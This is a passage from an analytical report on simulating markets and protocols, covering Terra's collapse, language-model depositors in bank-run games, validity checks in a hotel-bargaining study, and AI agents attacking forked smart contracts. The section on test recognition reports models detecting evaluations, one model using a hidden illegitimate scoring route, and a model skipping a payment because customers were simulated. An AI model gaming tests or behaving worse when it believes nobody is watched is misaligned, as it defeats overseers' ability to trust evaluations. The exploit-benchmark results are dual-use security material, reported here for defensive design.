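Terra had survived a scare in May 2021, when UST also lost its peg as Luna's total value fell close to that of UST. There was much less UST then, and Terra's developers made nearly all the exchanges into Luna themselves, presumably without selling the Luna. A US regulator alleges that a trading firm also bought UST to restore the price. Other investors didn't know about this support and apparently took the recovery as proof that the mechanism worked. A modeller who fitted simulated holders to these investors' behaviour after that episode would have built in the same false confidence. In 2022, investors knew roughly how much money was available to defend the peg, and that it was far less than the amount of UST.

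### Can random shocks stand in for a run?

Suppose some bad news makes people withdraw 10 million UST, and every unit withdrawn prompts other holders to withdraw r more. The total is

10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10/(1 − r) million

as long as r is below 1. At r = 0.5 the total is 20 million, and at 0.9 it is 100 million. At 1 or above, withdrawals continue until something stops them or nothing is left.

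Models that assume independent merchants or geometric Brownian motion set r to zero, because one departure or price change has no effect on the next. A modeller can still produce a fall of any size by raising the volatility, but that means choosing the size of the run. These models also can't show how r changes when, for example, Luna's value falls below that of UST or the protocol publishes its reserves. Data from calm years won't help much in estimating r either, since it is probably small in those years.

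After the collapse, Calandra and colleagues built a simulation that adds a reaction to the price by hand. At each step, someone either buys or sells UST, and the probability of a sale drifts up and down at random until the market enters a "panic zone". In one version, the market enters this zone when UST is more than 5% away from $1. Below that range, the probability of a sale tends to keep rising, and it rises faster the further the price has fallen.

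The first 270 simulations held volatility constant, and UST collapsed in 23 of them, never at the lowest volatility. In the next 30, volatility rose steadily during each run, and UST collapsed in 28. On average, those collapses came when volatility was about one and a half times the highest constant level tested. The 28 collapses are not an estimate of how likely Terra was to fail, because the researchers wrote the panic into the rules and then raised volatility to trigger it.

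The simulation is more useful for comparing repairs under the same panic. When the protocol used an outside reserve worth 20% of the UST supply to buy UST, only 7 of 30 runs ended in collapse. Making the protocol's exchange capacity recover faster after heavy use only reduced the number to 24. Yip compared 18 real stablecoins in May 2022 and also found that those with more reserve assets shrank less.

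But the panic zone begins at 5% because the modellers set it there. Finding out when holders would actually start to run requires observing them as they decide.

### Language models as depositors

Fu and colleagues did this in September 2026 with a framework called FRAIL, in which language models play the depositors of the bank in the earlier example. The game lasts 12 rounds, but the depositors don't know that. In each round, every depositor sees the bank's cash, assets and remaining deposits, and the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round. The depositors cannot communicate. Each reports a probability of withdrawing, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether the depositor withdraws.

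The bank can pay out at most 3.75 units per round, so withdrawals take at least three rounds to push it past the tipping point of 8.48. Depositors therefore have time to see a run developing and react.

In a second environment, debt rollover, eight creditors have lent to one borrower for seven rounds. Their loans come due two at a time, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. When a loan is due, the creditor can demand repayment or extend it for another round. The borrower has little cash, its first assets mature only in round 4, and selling them early brings 70% of face value.

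Fu and colleagues tested seven models and ran five episodes for each combination of model, environment and set of rules. When participants had no way to make commitments, 77% of the bank-run episodes and 83% of the debt-rollover episodes ended in failure. The researchers did not prompt the agents to destabilise anything, and both the bank and the borrower would have survived if everyone had stayed.

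In a third environment, 15 backers could pledge money to a project that needed 14 pledges to start. Only 23% of these episodes failed. A backer who hesitates can still pledge later, but a withdrawal from the bank can immediately force a sale at a loss.

### Three kinds of commitment

Fu and colleagues then let the participants promise not to leave. The program enforced the promises, so an agent could not break one on impulse. They compared three arrangements, which worked as follows in the bank:

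- The bank offers chosen depositors a payment for staying. Anyone who accepts is locked in for a fixed time. The bank pays only if it survives, but the promised payments count as debts in the meantime.
- The bank asks depositors to sign an agreement without payment. Those who sign can leave after one round's notice.
- The depositors form a coalition themselves. Members are locked in and can see how much the coalition holds, and they can vote to announce the total to outsiders. Leaving takes a three-round procedure, and nobody can rejoin.

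The bank survived this many times out of five:

| Model | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (unrelated to the network) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

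Coalitions reduced the failure rate from 77% to 26%. Over all the models, the three environments compare like this:

| Share of episodes that failed | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Commitments can work because the bank fails only if depositors withdraw more than 8.48 of the 15 units. Once they have locked up 6.52 units, they can withdraw all the rest without causing it to fail. The run is then no longer an equilibrium, and even a nervous depositor does better by staying, provided she knows about the lock. In the coalition episodes, depositors committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone.

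Fu and colleagues also found that early commitment was correlated with survival in the bank-run and debt-rollover environments. Episodes in which participants committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the models, because a model that commits readily might have stayed anyway.

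Unlike the two unpaid arrangements, payments add to the bank's debts. If the bank promises five depositors 0.05 each, it locks up 5 units but owes 0.25 more, which lowers the amount it can afford to lose from 8.48 to about 7.3. The remaining depositors hold 10 units, so they can still break the bank. In the simulations, the bank made such offers sparingly, and depositors committed 8.9 units on average, compared with 10.2 under the unpaid agreement and 11.9 in coalitions.

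Coalitions worked best in bank runs, while unpaid agreements worked best in debt rollover. The differences were very small in the main experiment, where the bank survived 26 times out of 35 with coalitions and 25 with agreements, and the borrower survived 20 times with coalitions and 22 with agreements. They were larger in a harsher version that Fu and colleagues ran with four of the models. There the bank survived 15 times out of 20 with coalitions and 6 with agreements, while the borrower survived 5 times with coalitions and 16 with agreements. So the reversal is probably real, at least for these four models. Fu and colleagues attribute it to differences in timing and debt structure, but no experiment isolated the cause.

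The experiments also don't separate the effect of the commitments from the effect of information. Without commitments, depositors saw only figures from the previous round, whereas with commitments they could receive announcements during the current round, before deciding whether to withdraw.

A smart contract could enforce promises like these by holding the tokens until the lock expires. But the coalition's vote would need some care, because FRAIL counts votes by member, and on a blockchain one holder could join under many identities and decide alone what the coalition announces.

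### How far the failure rates can be trusted

Fu and colleagues chose parameters so that success would be possible but uncertain. The borrower in the debt-rollover environment is especially fragile. If both creditors whose loans come due in round 1 demand repayment, the borrower has to sell about 2.63 units of assets at a loss. It then has 6.87 units left to cover eventual debts of 6.89, so two cautious agents out of eight are enough to make it default immediately. A rate of 83% under these conditions is weak evidence of how often real borrowers would fail.

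The result for banks depends less on a narrow choice of parameters. In a more favourable version, the assets pay 1.18 instead of 1.131 and the bank starts with more cash, so by the same calculation as before, it can lose about 11.5 of its 15 units. The bank still failed in 17 of 20 episodes without commitments. However, the four models in this test did not include DeepSeek or MiniMax, whose depositors had been the steadiest.

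Having the agents report a chance of withdrawing may exaggerate the runs. If all 15 depositors reported a 7% chance in every round, which suggests confidence in the bank, about 58% of the deposits would still be gone after 12 rounds, slightly more than the bank can lose. Most baseline depositors reported much higher chances, with the average rising towards 53%, so this effect can't explain the main result. It could still matter in close cases, and Fu and colleagues did not run a version in which agents choose to stay or leave.

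Like Gauntlet's 30 clean runs, five episodes are too few to estimate a survival rate precisely. By Fu and colleagues' 95% intervals, a model whose bank failed all five times could still have a true survival rate of up to 43%, so the exact order of most models is uncertain. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between DeepSeek, whose bank survived all five episodes without commitments, and four other models, whose banks failed all five.

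### Which equilibrium a population reaches

The Diamond–Dybvig analysis identifies both equilibria, the tipping point, and the size of the lock that prevents a run. A designer can derive these results with a few lines of algebra, and they hold for any depositors who want more money. Simulating language models would be a slow and unreliable way to find the same results.

However, the algebra can't explain why DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Sol depositors behaved differently, because both groups faced identical rules and payoffs. One group stayed every time and the other withdrew every time. The difference must come from how each model predicts others will behave or how it responds to risk, which a designer can learn only by observing the models. The main thing simulation adds here is evidence about which equilibrium a particular population reaches. Terra's modellers had no such evidence about UST holders,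 and their random shocks could not provide it.

The evidence applies only to the population in the simulation. In every FRAIL episode, all the participants ran on the same model, which makes their decisions unusually similar. Terra's analysis made the opposite error by treating merchants as independent. Real depositors would probably use a mixture of models, and the result for a mixture need not be the average of the results for each model.

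Suppose seven of the 15 depositors use DeepSeek and eight use GPT-5.6 Sol. If the seven stay whatever happens, the bank survives even if the other eight flee. With only six DeepSeek depositors, it can fail. But DeepSeek depositors are only known to stay when all the other depositors also use DeepSeek. They may well leave when they see half the deposits disappear, and finding out would require an experiment with mixed populations.

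## When a simulated result comes from the setup

The bank experiments describe only the models that took part in them. A designer can also misjudge those same models if an effect that seems to come from the agents or the rules comes from the surrounding software instead. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a study contains and measures what it claims to. A simulated seller should actually pursue profit, and an experiment on a rule should change only that rule.

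Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, checked whether a result from their own simulation of hotel bookings came from its setup. Two rules meant to protect buyers had seemed to make the market work much better, but most of that improvement did not hold up when they checked.

### Two rules for a hotel market

In each conversation, one copy of a language model plays a guest and another plays a hotel. Zhu and Chang gave each guest hidden values for features such as breakfast, a view or late checkout, and a fallback, such as a room elsewhere. The hotel asks two rounds of questions and then makes an offer. If the guest accepts a package S at price p, the results are:

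guest's gain = V(S) − p − o

hotel's profit = p − C(S)

welfare = V(S) − C(S) − o

Here V is the package's value to the guest, C its cost to the hotel, and o the value of the fallback. Suppose a room is worth 150 to the guest and costs the hotel 80, and the fallback is worth 20. The deal creates welfare of 50 at any price. Cutting the price from 120 to 100 only moves 20 from the hotel to the guest. A rule can therefore raise welfare only if it leads to more deals or better packages.

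The first rule blocks questions and answers about the guest's budget, urgency and alternatives. The second lets the hotel require only the essential features and makes everything else optional. Zhu and Chang tested the rules on 30 guests with three sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models. With both rules in force, average welfare rose for all three model sizes.

But the offers also had a different format. Without the rules, the hotel had to name one price for one bundle, and the guest accepted or rejected it. With the rules, the hotel priced each extra separately, and a program picked the best combination for the guest.

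That format alone can produce a deal that would otherwise fail. Suppose a room is worth 100 to a guest and costs her 80, breakfast is worth 5 and costs her 12, and her fallback is worth 15. The bundle would gain her 13, less than her fallback, so she refuses it. If she can decline the breakfast, she gains 20 and accepts, even though the hotel charges the same prices.

Zhu and Chang reran the experiment with the same format and the same choosing program in every condition:

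| Model size (parameters) | Original effect on welfare | Effect with the same format | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

They do not conclude that the rules do harm, because the direction of the effect varies with model size and each guest had only one conversation under each set of rules.

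### Repeating the best cases

The effect on the largest model appears to have mostly survived, but it depends on very few guests. The share of conversations that ended in a deal rose from 77% to 90%, or about four more deals among 30 guests. The four guests who benefited most gained 251, 191, 270 and 204 units, or 916 in total. The average gain over all 30 guests was 23.8 units, or about 714 in total, so the other 26 guests together had a net loss of about 202 units.

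Zhu and Chang ran three new conversations for each of those four guests under each condition. The average effects were now +83.7, −68.3, 0 and +135, and their mean fell from 229 to 37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. The largest of 30 noisy results tend to be inflated by chance. Replacing the old figures with the new ones lowers the average over all 30 guests to about −2. That overcorrects, because nobody repeated the worst cases, some of which were probably lowered by chance.

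About half the variation in the repeated conversations came from differences between runs with the same guest and the same rules. The rules accounted for 4.9%. Runs varied this much even though Zhu and Chang had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to a low 0.2.

### Hotels that ignored their incentives

Both rules are meant to restrain a hotel that tries to maximize its profit. Zhu and Chang tested whether the simulated hotel behaved this way by giving the 14-billion-parameter model three different prompts, each in six conversations. The hotel earned an average of 25.8 with a cooperative prompt, 57.5 with the standard "self-interested" prompt, and only 33.8 under explicit pressure to make a profit, although it asked more prying questions under that pressure. Eighteen conversations are too few to establish that pressure lowers profits, but the results don't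 show that the prompts control how hard the hotel pursues profit.

Zhu and Chang then replaced the model with two scripted hotels and tested them on 60 guests. The first script finds the most profitable offer. It includes a breakfast that costs 10 and is worth 15 to the guest, because it can charge 15, but leaves out a breakfast worth 6, because that would lose money. This greedy hotel therefore already creates as much welfare as possible and keeps all of it as profit. The second script forces guests to take up to two extras that cost more to provide than they are worth to the guest.

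| Scripted hotel | Change in guests' gain | Change in hotel's profit | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | +44.0 | −68.5 | −24.5 |
| Wasteful | +44.0 | −25.3 | +18.7 |

Judged only by the guests' gain, the rules would look equally good in both cases. Whether they raise welfare depends on which script is closer to a real hotel, and the language-model hotel was too erratic to show which one is. The wasteful script is also a positive control, a case with a known benefit that confirms the simulation can detect one.

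### "Invalid" and "Inconclusive"

Zhu and Chang set four conditions for a claim about a rule. The agents must respond to their incentives, only the rule may change, the effect must exceed the variation between runs, and the study must report deals, gains, profits and welfare together. They call a result "Invalid" if a known design flaw breaks the link between it and the claim, and "Inconclusive" if the question is sound but the evidence is too weak to answer it.

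The original result is Invalid because the format changed along with the rules. The corrected one is Inconclusive because of the unstable results and the doubts about the hotel's incentives. Neither verdict means the rules don't work. More runs could settle an inconclusive result, but even a million runs of the original design would only measure the effect of the format more precisely.

The hotel study is narrow. It used one family of small models, and 43 of the 60 guests had fallbacks with negative value, so they would accept almost anything. Better models might well pass the incentive test, but the problem with the offer format would remain, because that format is part of the mechanism.

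*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured how much such details matter by giving the same four buyers and four sellers five trading procedures. They realised 88.6% of the possible gains when a central program collected sealed offers and matched them, but 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised 100% with central matching and 35.2% in a double auction, where buyers and sellers posted offers in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised 63.8% with central matching and 81.4% in the double auction. A designer who compares models under one procedure therefore can't assume that the ranking holds under another.

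### A town that accounts for every payment

Larger simulations can also go wrong when money appears or disappears by mistake. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) models a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, where 100 language-model agents work, shop and run some of the 762 businesses, usually for two simulated weeks. To prevent such errors, the model lets money enter or leave only through recorded accounts for tourists and the government.

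One program checks each run when it ends. A second program, written in a different language, recalculates the results from the raw records and confirms that the change in each agent's balance equals the sum of that agent's payments. The total matched the agents' balances at all 41,328 hourly checks in 91 runs.

These checks let us follow a shock through the economy. When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue was 4.62 times as high, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each took in 3.07 times as much. Wages rose by only 3%, which could be chance, and owners changed about 0.3% of prices. Of roughly 1.05 million rupees in extra revenue, about 7,000 reached workers. Because the audit would have caught a bug that lost wage payments, we can be confident that the businesses kept the rest.

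Regmi and colleagues also gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each. Over the next 311 hours, the agents spent 3.3% of the money according to their balances, or 4.0% according to the purchase records. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. A designer who tested a token giveaway on these agents would conclude that it hardly stimulates trade, which might be true for the agents but not for human users.

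Accurate accounts of the agents' behavior do not explain it. Owners used the price-changing tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run, and Regmi and colleagues did not test whether a reminder would change that. More than 94% of invitations to talk failed, mainly because the platform capped the number of conversations. Someone who saw only how little the agents talked might have concluded that they were unsociable.

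The length of a run also affects the conclusion. After two weeks, the correlation between agents' initial and final wealth was 0.964, so the distribution of wealth looked fixed. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, though the 26-week figure comes from a single run.

When Regmi and colleagues replaced their main model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed. Median wealth fell by 23%, and failures of economic actions more than doubled. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though they tested this with only six pairs of runs. They also had to repair the software that ran gpt-oss-20b, which had been corrupting 16% to 35% of the model's actions. An early test with only three tools had a 100% success rate, so it would not have revealed the fault.

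### Testing the participant itself

A designer who simulates human borrowers has to infer their behaviour from records made under old rules, and Lucas warned that this behaviour may change under new ones. The designer can test an AI participant directly under the new rules and restart it from the same point a thousand times. This is an advantage over any simulation of people, but the results apply only to the version, prompt and tools tested.

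The participants' owners choose the prompt and tools, and the model can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, cautions that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. Chupilkin likewise warns that providers' changes may prevent an exact rerun of his experiment. A test can be repeated after each update, but a contract that nobody can alter may outlast many versions of the models that use it.

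Simulated populations are also often more uniform than real ones. The hotel study used the same model on both sides, and the bank experiments used one model for all their depositors. Zhu and Chang suspect that copies of one model may bargain less aggressively with each other. They suggest that the easiest way to find out is to pair models from different families under the same prompts.

### Models that recognise a test

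Even the right model may behave differently because it recognises the simulation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. Given a random test and a random real interaction, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best in its family. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result.

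Model outputs sometimes mention the possibility of a test without any prompting. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what it can conclude from its own alignment tests.

In one of those tests, the software around some hacking problems contained a hidden, illegitimate way to score. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use it most of the time, and Astra never did. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that in at least half of the cases Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, so its restraint may not carry over to real work.

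A model that recognises a simulation could also behave worse, if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a benchmark from Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year. In slides from a talk by the company, published by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Fable 5 says that its customers are simulated as a reason to skip a payment. This is the more worrying case for a market simulation, because a designer might add penalties for misconduct that real customers would never have encountered.

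The evidence is mixed on how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misconduct more likely in some scenarios. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites newer work by Knecht and others, who found that models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what they did.

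Models can also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied internally distinguished tests from real use. It reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Play money and invented businesses, as in Magentic Marketplace, are strong clues that a market is simulated. A designer could test a simulated market's records with a benchmark like that of Li and colleagues, then remove any clues that reveal the simulation and see whether the agents trade differently.

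### Language-model traders and human traders

For some markets, economists have decades of experiments with people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* used one of these experiments to test whether models can stand in for people and whether rules that suit people also suit models. It repeated a double auction that the economist Vernon Smith described in a 1962 paper, with LLMs in place of the human traders.

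Eleven buyers have private values from $0.75 to $3.25, and eleven sellers have costs over the same range. The competitive equilibrium is six trades at $2.00, though no trader knows this. In each of five rounds, a trader can buy or sell one unit. The program picks traders at random, up to 300 times a round, and each can improve on the best offer so far or accept one from the other side. Each model played all the traders in ten separate runs. The last round compares like this:

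| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion around $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |

Among people, dispersion fell from 11.8% in the first round to 3.5% in the last. Only GPT-5.4 mini showed a similar decline, and it started from 27.6%.

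The main reason is that the models usually improved on an offer by one cent. If the best bid is $1 and the lowest asking price is $3, closing the gap this way takes about 200 of the round's 300 turns. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap had nearly closed, so many rounds ended before worthwhile trades took place. More turns might have allowed more trades, but the market would still have been slow.

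For this purpose, Gode and Sunder's random bidders, who were kept from trading at a loss, may be a better stand-in for people than GPT-5.4. The results of a double auction also depend more on how traders bid than their experiment suggested. Random bidders often change their prices by large amounts and close the gap between bid and ask by chance, while a model can keep holding out for a slightly better price.

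Limiting the number of offers is a small rule change that might help AI traders. In Chupilkin's double auction, each trader could act only once per period, and GPT-5 realised 89.1% of the possible gains. This is only a hint, because the models and values were different.

No simple correction can convert results between models and people, because models did worse than people in the double auction but were more truthful than people under deferred acceptance. A designer needs a human benchmark before using models to represent people, and needs to test models before opening a market that has worked well for people to AI agents. The double auction also makes collusion harder to identify. GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above $2.00 in every round, so a price above equilibrium may only mean that the traders haven't found the equilibrium.

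### Agents that start at the equilibrium

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes simulating the token economy of NetX, a planned blockchain for AI agents, and takes its benchmark from theory. cadCAD would simulate how tokens are created, taxed and destroyed, while Mesa, a Python package for agent-based models, would simulate agents that behave differently from one another. The agents' starting strategies would come from a separate equilibrium analysis.

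That analysis does not exist yet. According to the proposal, nobody has defined what the agents want or proved that honesty is in their interest. Its settings are provisional and include a deposit of 100 tokens per agent, a penalty of 5% of the deposit for each violation, and a fee of 10 tokens for filing a dispute.

Suppose cheating gains an agent 2 tokens, the penalty for being caught is 5 tokens, and the network catches half of all cheats. The expected penalty is 2.5 tokens, so honesty is the best strategy, and the modeller programs the agents to be honest. Now a crisis overloads the network's jurors, and the network catches only one cheat in five. The expected penalty falls to 1 token, so cheating becomes profitable. But the simulated agents stay honest because they were programmed to, and the economy appears to survive the crisis.

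The fee creates a similar problem. If the network relies on victims to report cheating, someone who has lost 2 tokens is unlikely to pay 10 to report it unless they expect to get the fee back. The chance of catching a cheat then depends on other agents' decisions, and a simulation based on an analysis that treats it as fixed would repeat the error.

Such a simulation can still find failures that don't depend on a new strategy. An equilibrium may be unstable, as can happen under Ethereum's fee rule, or the system may return to it too slowly after a shock. Small errors, delays and differences between agents can add up. The proposal is to compare simulated long-run token supply, fees and concentration of wealth with the formulas' predictions. A mismatch would be informative, but a match would only weakly support the theory, because the agents' behaviour comes from the same theory.

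The proposal's four stress scenarios are a mass sale of large deposits, a surge in trading after a stablecoin loses its peg, a coordinated exit by a large coalition, and a default that spreads between groups of businesses. The coordinated exit adds most clearly to the mathematical analysis, because an equilibrium means only that no agent can gain by deviating alone. For each scenario, the modellers would record the largest loss and the time to recovery.

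However, these scenarios impose the crisis, much as Terra's modellers imposed their recession, so they can't show whether agents would choose to leave. The proposal also limits the coalition to the largest size its anti-monopoly rules allow, although one owner with many Sybil identities could exceed that. Increasing the size of the exit until the system fails would be more useful, because it gives a breaking point that doesn't depend on a guess about who will leave.

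The simulation can reveal failures in the incentives only if at least some agents can abandon the equilibrium strategy when another one pays better. Its description omits how they would do so. A simple positive control, like Zhu and Chang's wasteful hotel, would be a scripted agent that cheats whenever the expected penalty is less than the gain. If the simulated economy still looks healthy when many such agents join and jurors are scarce, the modellers should first suspect their measurements. Even this agent could not bribe a juror, who would earn 5 tokens per case under the proposal, unless the modellers had added bribery to its list of actions.

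## Searching for strategies the designer did not list

Designers can find strategies they did not think of by having a program search for profitable ones, or by letting AI agents attack the real code on a private copy of the chain. Both methods miss some strategies because those strategies are not moves in the protocol. Theorists found an important class of these by working out what promises a smart contract lets its owner make.

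### Adding best responses one at a time

When a protocol is too complicated to write as equations but can still be simulated, researchers can use empirical game-theoretic analysis. They query the simulator, use the results to estimate a smaller game, and solve that game instead, as *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) explains. The computer scientist Michael Wellman and his co-authors developed much of the method. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) cites applications ranging from a supply-chain trading contest to the removal of space debris.

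*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) gives the automated version as pseudocode, which comes down to four steps:

1. Start with a few strategies for each participant and simulate every combination.
2. Solve the resulting game, for example by finding an equilibrium.
3. For each participant, train a new strategy against opponents who play that solution.
4. Add the new strategies, simulate the missing combinations, and go back to step 2.

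According to *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023), Phelps and others first automated the third step in 2006 with a genetic search. Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning for it in 2009, and in 2017 Lanctot and others built a general version called policy-space response oracles.

Suppose a protocol shares 90 tokens a week equally among all registered accounts, and each account costs its owner 10 tokens to run. There are two participants. The designer simulates two strategies, staying out and running one account. Joining pays whatever the other participant does, so both join, and each gains 45 − 10 = 35. The program then searches for a better reply to a rival with one account and finds that two accounts earn 60 − 20 = 40. The table shows one participant's weekly gain:

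| | Rival stays out | Rival runs one | Rival runs two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run one account | 80 | 35 | 20 |
| Run two accounts | 70 | 40 | 25 |

Running one account each is no longer an equilibrium. Against a rival who has joined, two accounts always gain more than one, so both participants open two and gain 25 each. The program searches again, but a third account would lower a participant's gain to 24 and a fourth to 20, so the search stops. A designer who had stopped after the first round would have expected the participants to keep a combined 70 of the 90 tokens instead of 50.

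In this example, we can check every possible number of accounts and confirm that the search ended at a true equilibrium. In a real application, the payoffs are averages over noisy runs. If a participant's gain has a standard deviation of 50 tokens across runs, a designer needs about 800 runs of each pairing for a difference of 5 tokens to be twice its standard error. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten interchangeable participants can divide themselves among five strategies in 1,001 ways.

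Finding a profitable deviation proves that the previous solution was not an equilibrium of the simulated game. Failing to find one does not prove that the solution is an equilibrium, because a better learning algorithm or more training might find one. Even if it is an equilibrium, two participants might gain by deviating together, and the game might have other equilibria that the search never reached.

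The search also covers only strategies the simulator allows. It could have found reward farming at MakerDAO only if the simulated borrowers could open loans after seeing the reward and then liquidate themselves.

### AI agents that attack copied contracts

On a forked chain, a tester can attack copies of the actual contracts, with their real balances, without affecting anyone. AI agents can use the fork to look for attacks that nobody has described to them. *CyberChainBench* (2026), one of several benchmarks of this kind, lets agents trace how contracts call one another and blocks their access to live protocols.

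In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, released SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two similar blockchains. For each contract, an AI agent gets a forked chain, the source code, data on balances and exchanges, and 60 minutes. It starts with a million units of the chain's currency, so lack of capital is hardly an obstacle. It succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 units more.

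Ten models had eight attempts at each of the 405 contracts. Together they exploited 207, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. The models may have read about many of these attacks in training, so Xiao and colleagues also looked at just the contracts attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, or 56%, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum, so the dollar total depends mostly on which contracts happened to hold a lot of money.

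Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently exploited it. The low price is the more useful result for a designer, who could run GPT-5 a thousand times on a single new contract for about $1,200.

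The newest results on SCONE-bench are much stronger. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 12 contracts whose attacks were reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, taking $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The paper calculates that the amount taken has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, but with only 12 contracts, that rate depends heavily on one or two large cases.

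OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released another benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. It tests whether agents can detect, repair and exploit flaws, most of which come from public auditing contests. The current version of OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) lists 117 flaws from 40 audits and gives GPT-5.3-Codex an exploit score of 71.0%, up from 33.3% for GPT-5. The launch version had 120 flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that the best agent detected 45.6% of them and that GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5%. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark and found at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

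Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, got quite different results. When they reran the exploit tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored at most 49.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%. They then gave five agents forked chains from just before 22 real attacks, all too recent for the models to have seen. The agents had six hours for each, and all 110 attempts failed. Yet the best agent identified 65% of the flaws when it only had to report them.

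| Test | Cases | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, full set, ten models together | 405 | 207 |
| SCONE-bench, after knowledge cutoffs, three models together | 34 | 19 |
| SCONE-bench, 2026 attacks, Mythos Preview | 12 | 12 |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026 attacks, five agents | 22 | 0 |

Mythos Preview is newer than the five models that Peng and colleagues tested, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 is older than all five and still exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench. The amount of help the agents get probably matters too. SCONE-bench gives them data on the target, plenty of money, a tool for finding trading routes and eight attempts, while the agents in Peng and colleagues' test had to look up the chain's state and obtain the tokens they needed. Peng and colleagues report that these agents spent most of their time reading code and often gave up after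 failed transactions. An agent may therefore find nothing because it lacks the right tools, not because the contract is safe.

### Coding errors and incentive flaws

The two flaws in the newly launched contracts were coding errors. One contract had a function that should only have displayed information but could change balances. The other did not check who was entitled to collect certain fees. A designer can separate such errors from incentive flaws by asking whether the attack would still work if the code implemented the intended rules correctly. By this test, Compound's overpayment of COMP was a coding error, while the CRV short sale on Aave exploited an incentive flaw.

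SCONE-bench counts any sufficient gain as a success, whatever its cause, so an agent could in principle find an incentive flaw nobody had thought of. Conventional detection tools are more limited. *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) tested tools on attacks that manipulate the economic data a protocol relies on, such as prices or liquidity. Tools that examine compiled code covered only 38.5% and 44.4% of the flaws in two categories involving complex economic logic, because they look for predefined patterns. GPTScan, which adds a language model, has a similar weakness. It analysed one vulnerable contract correctly but missed the flaw because the relevant functions did not match its rule for price manipulation.

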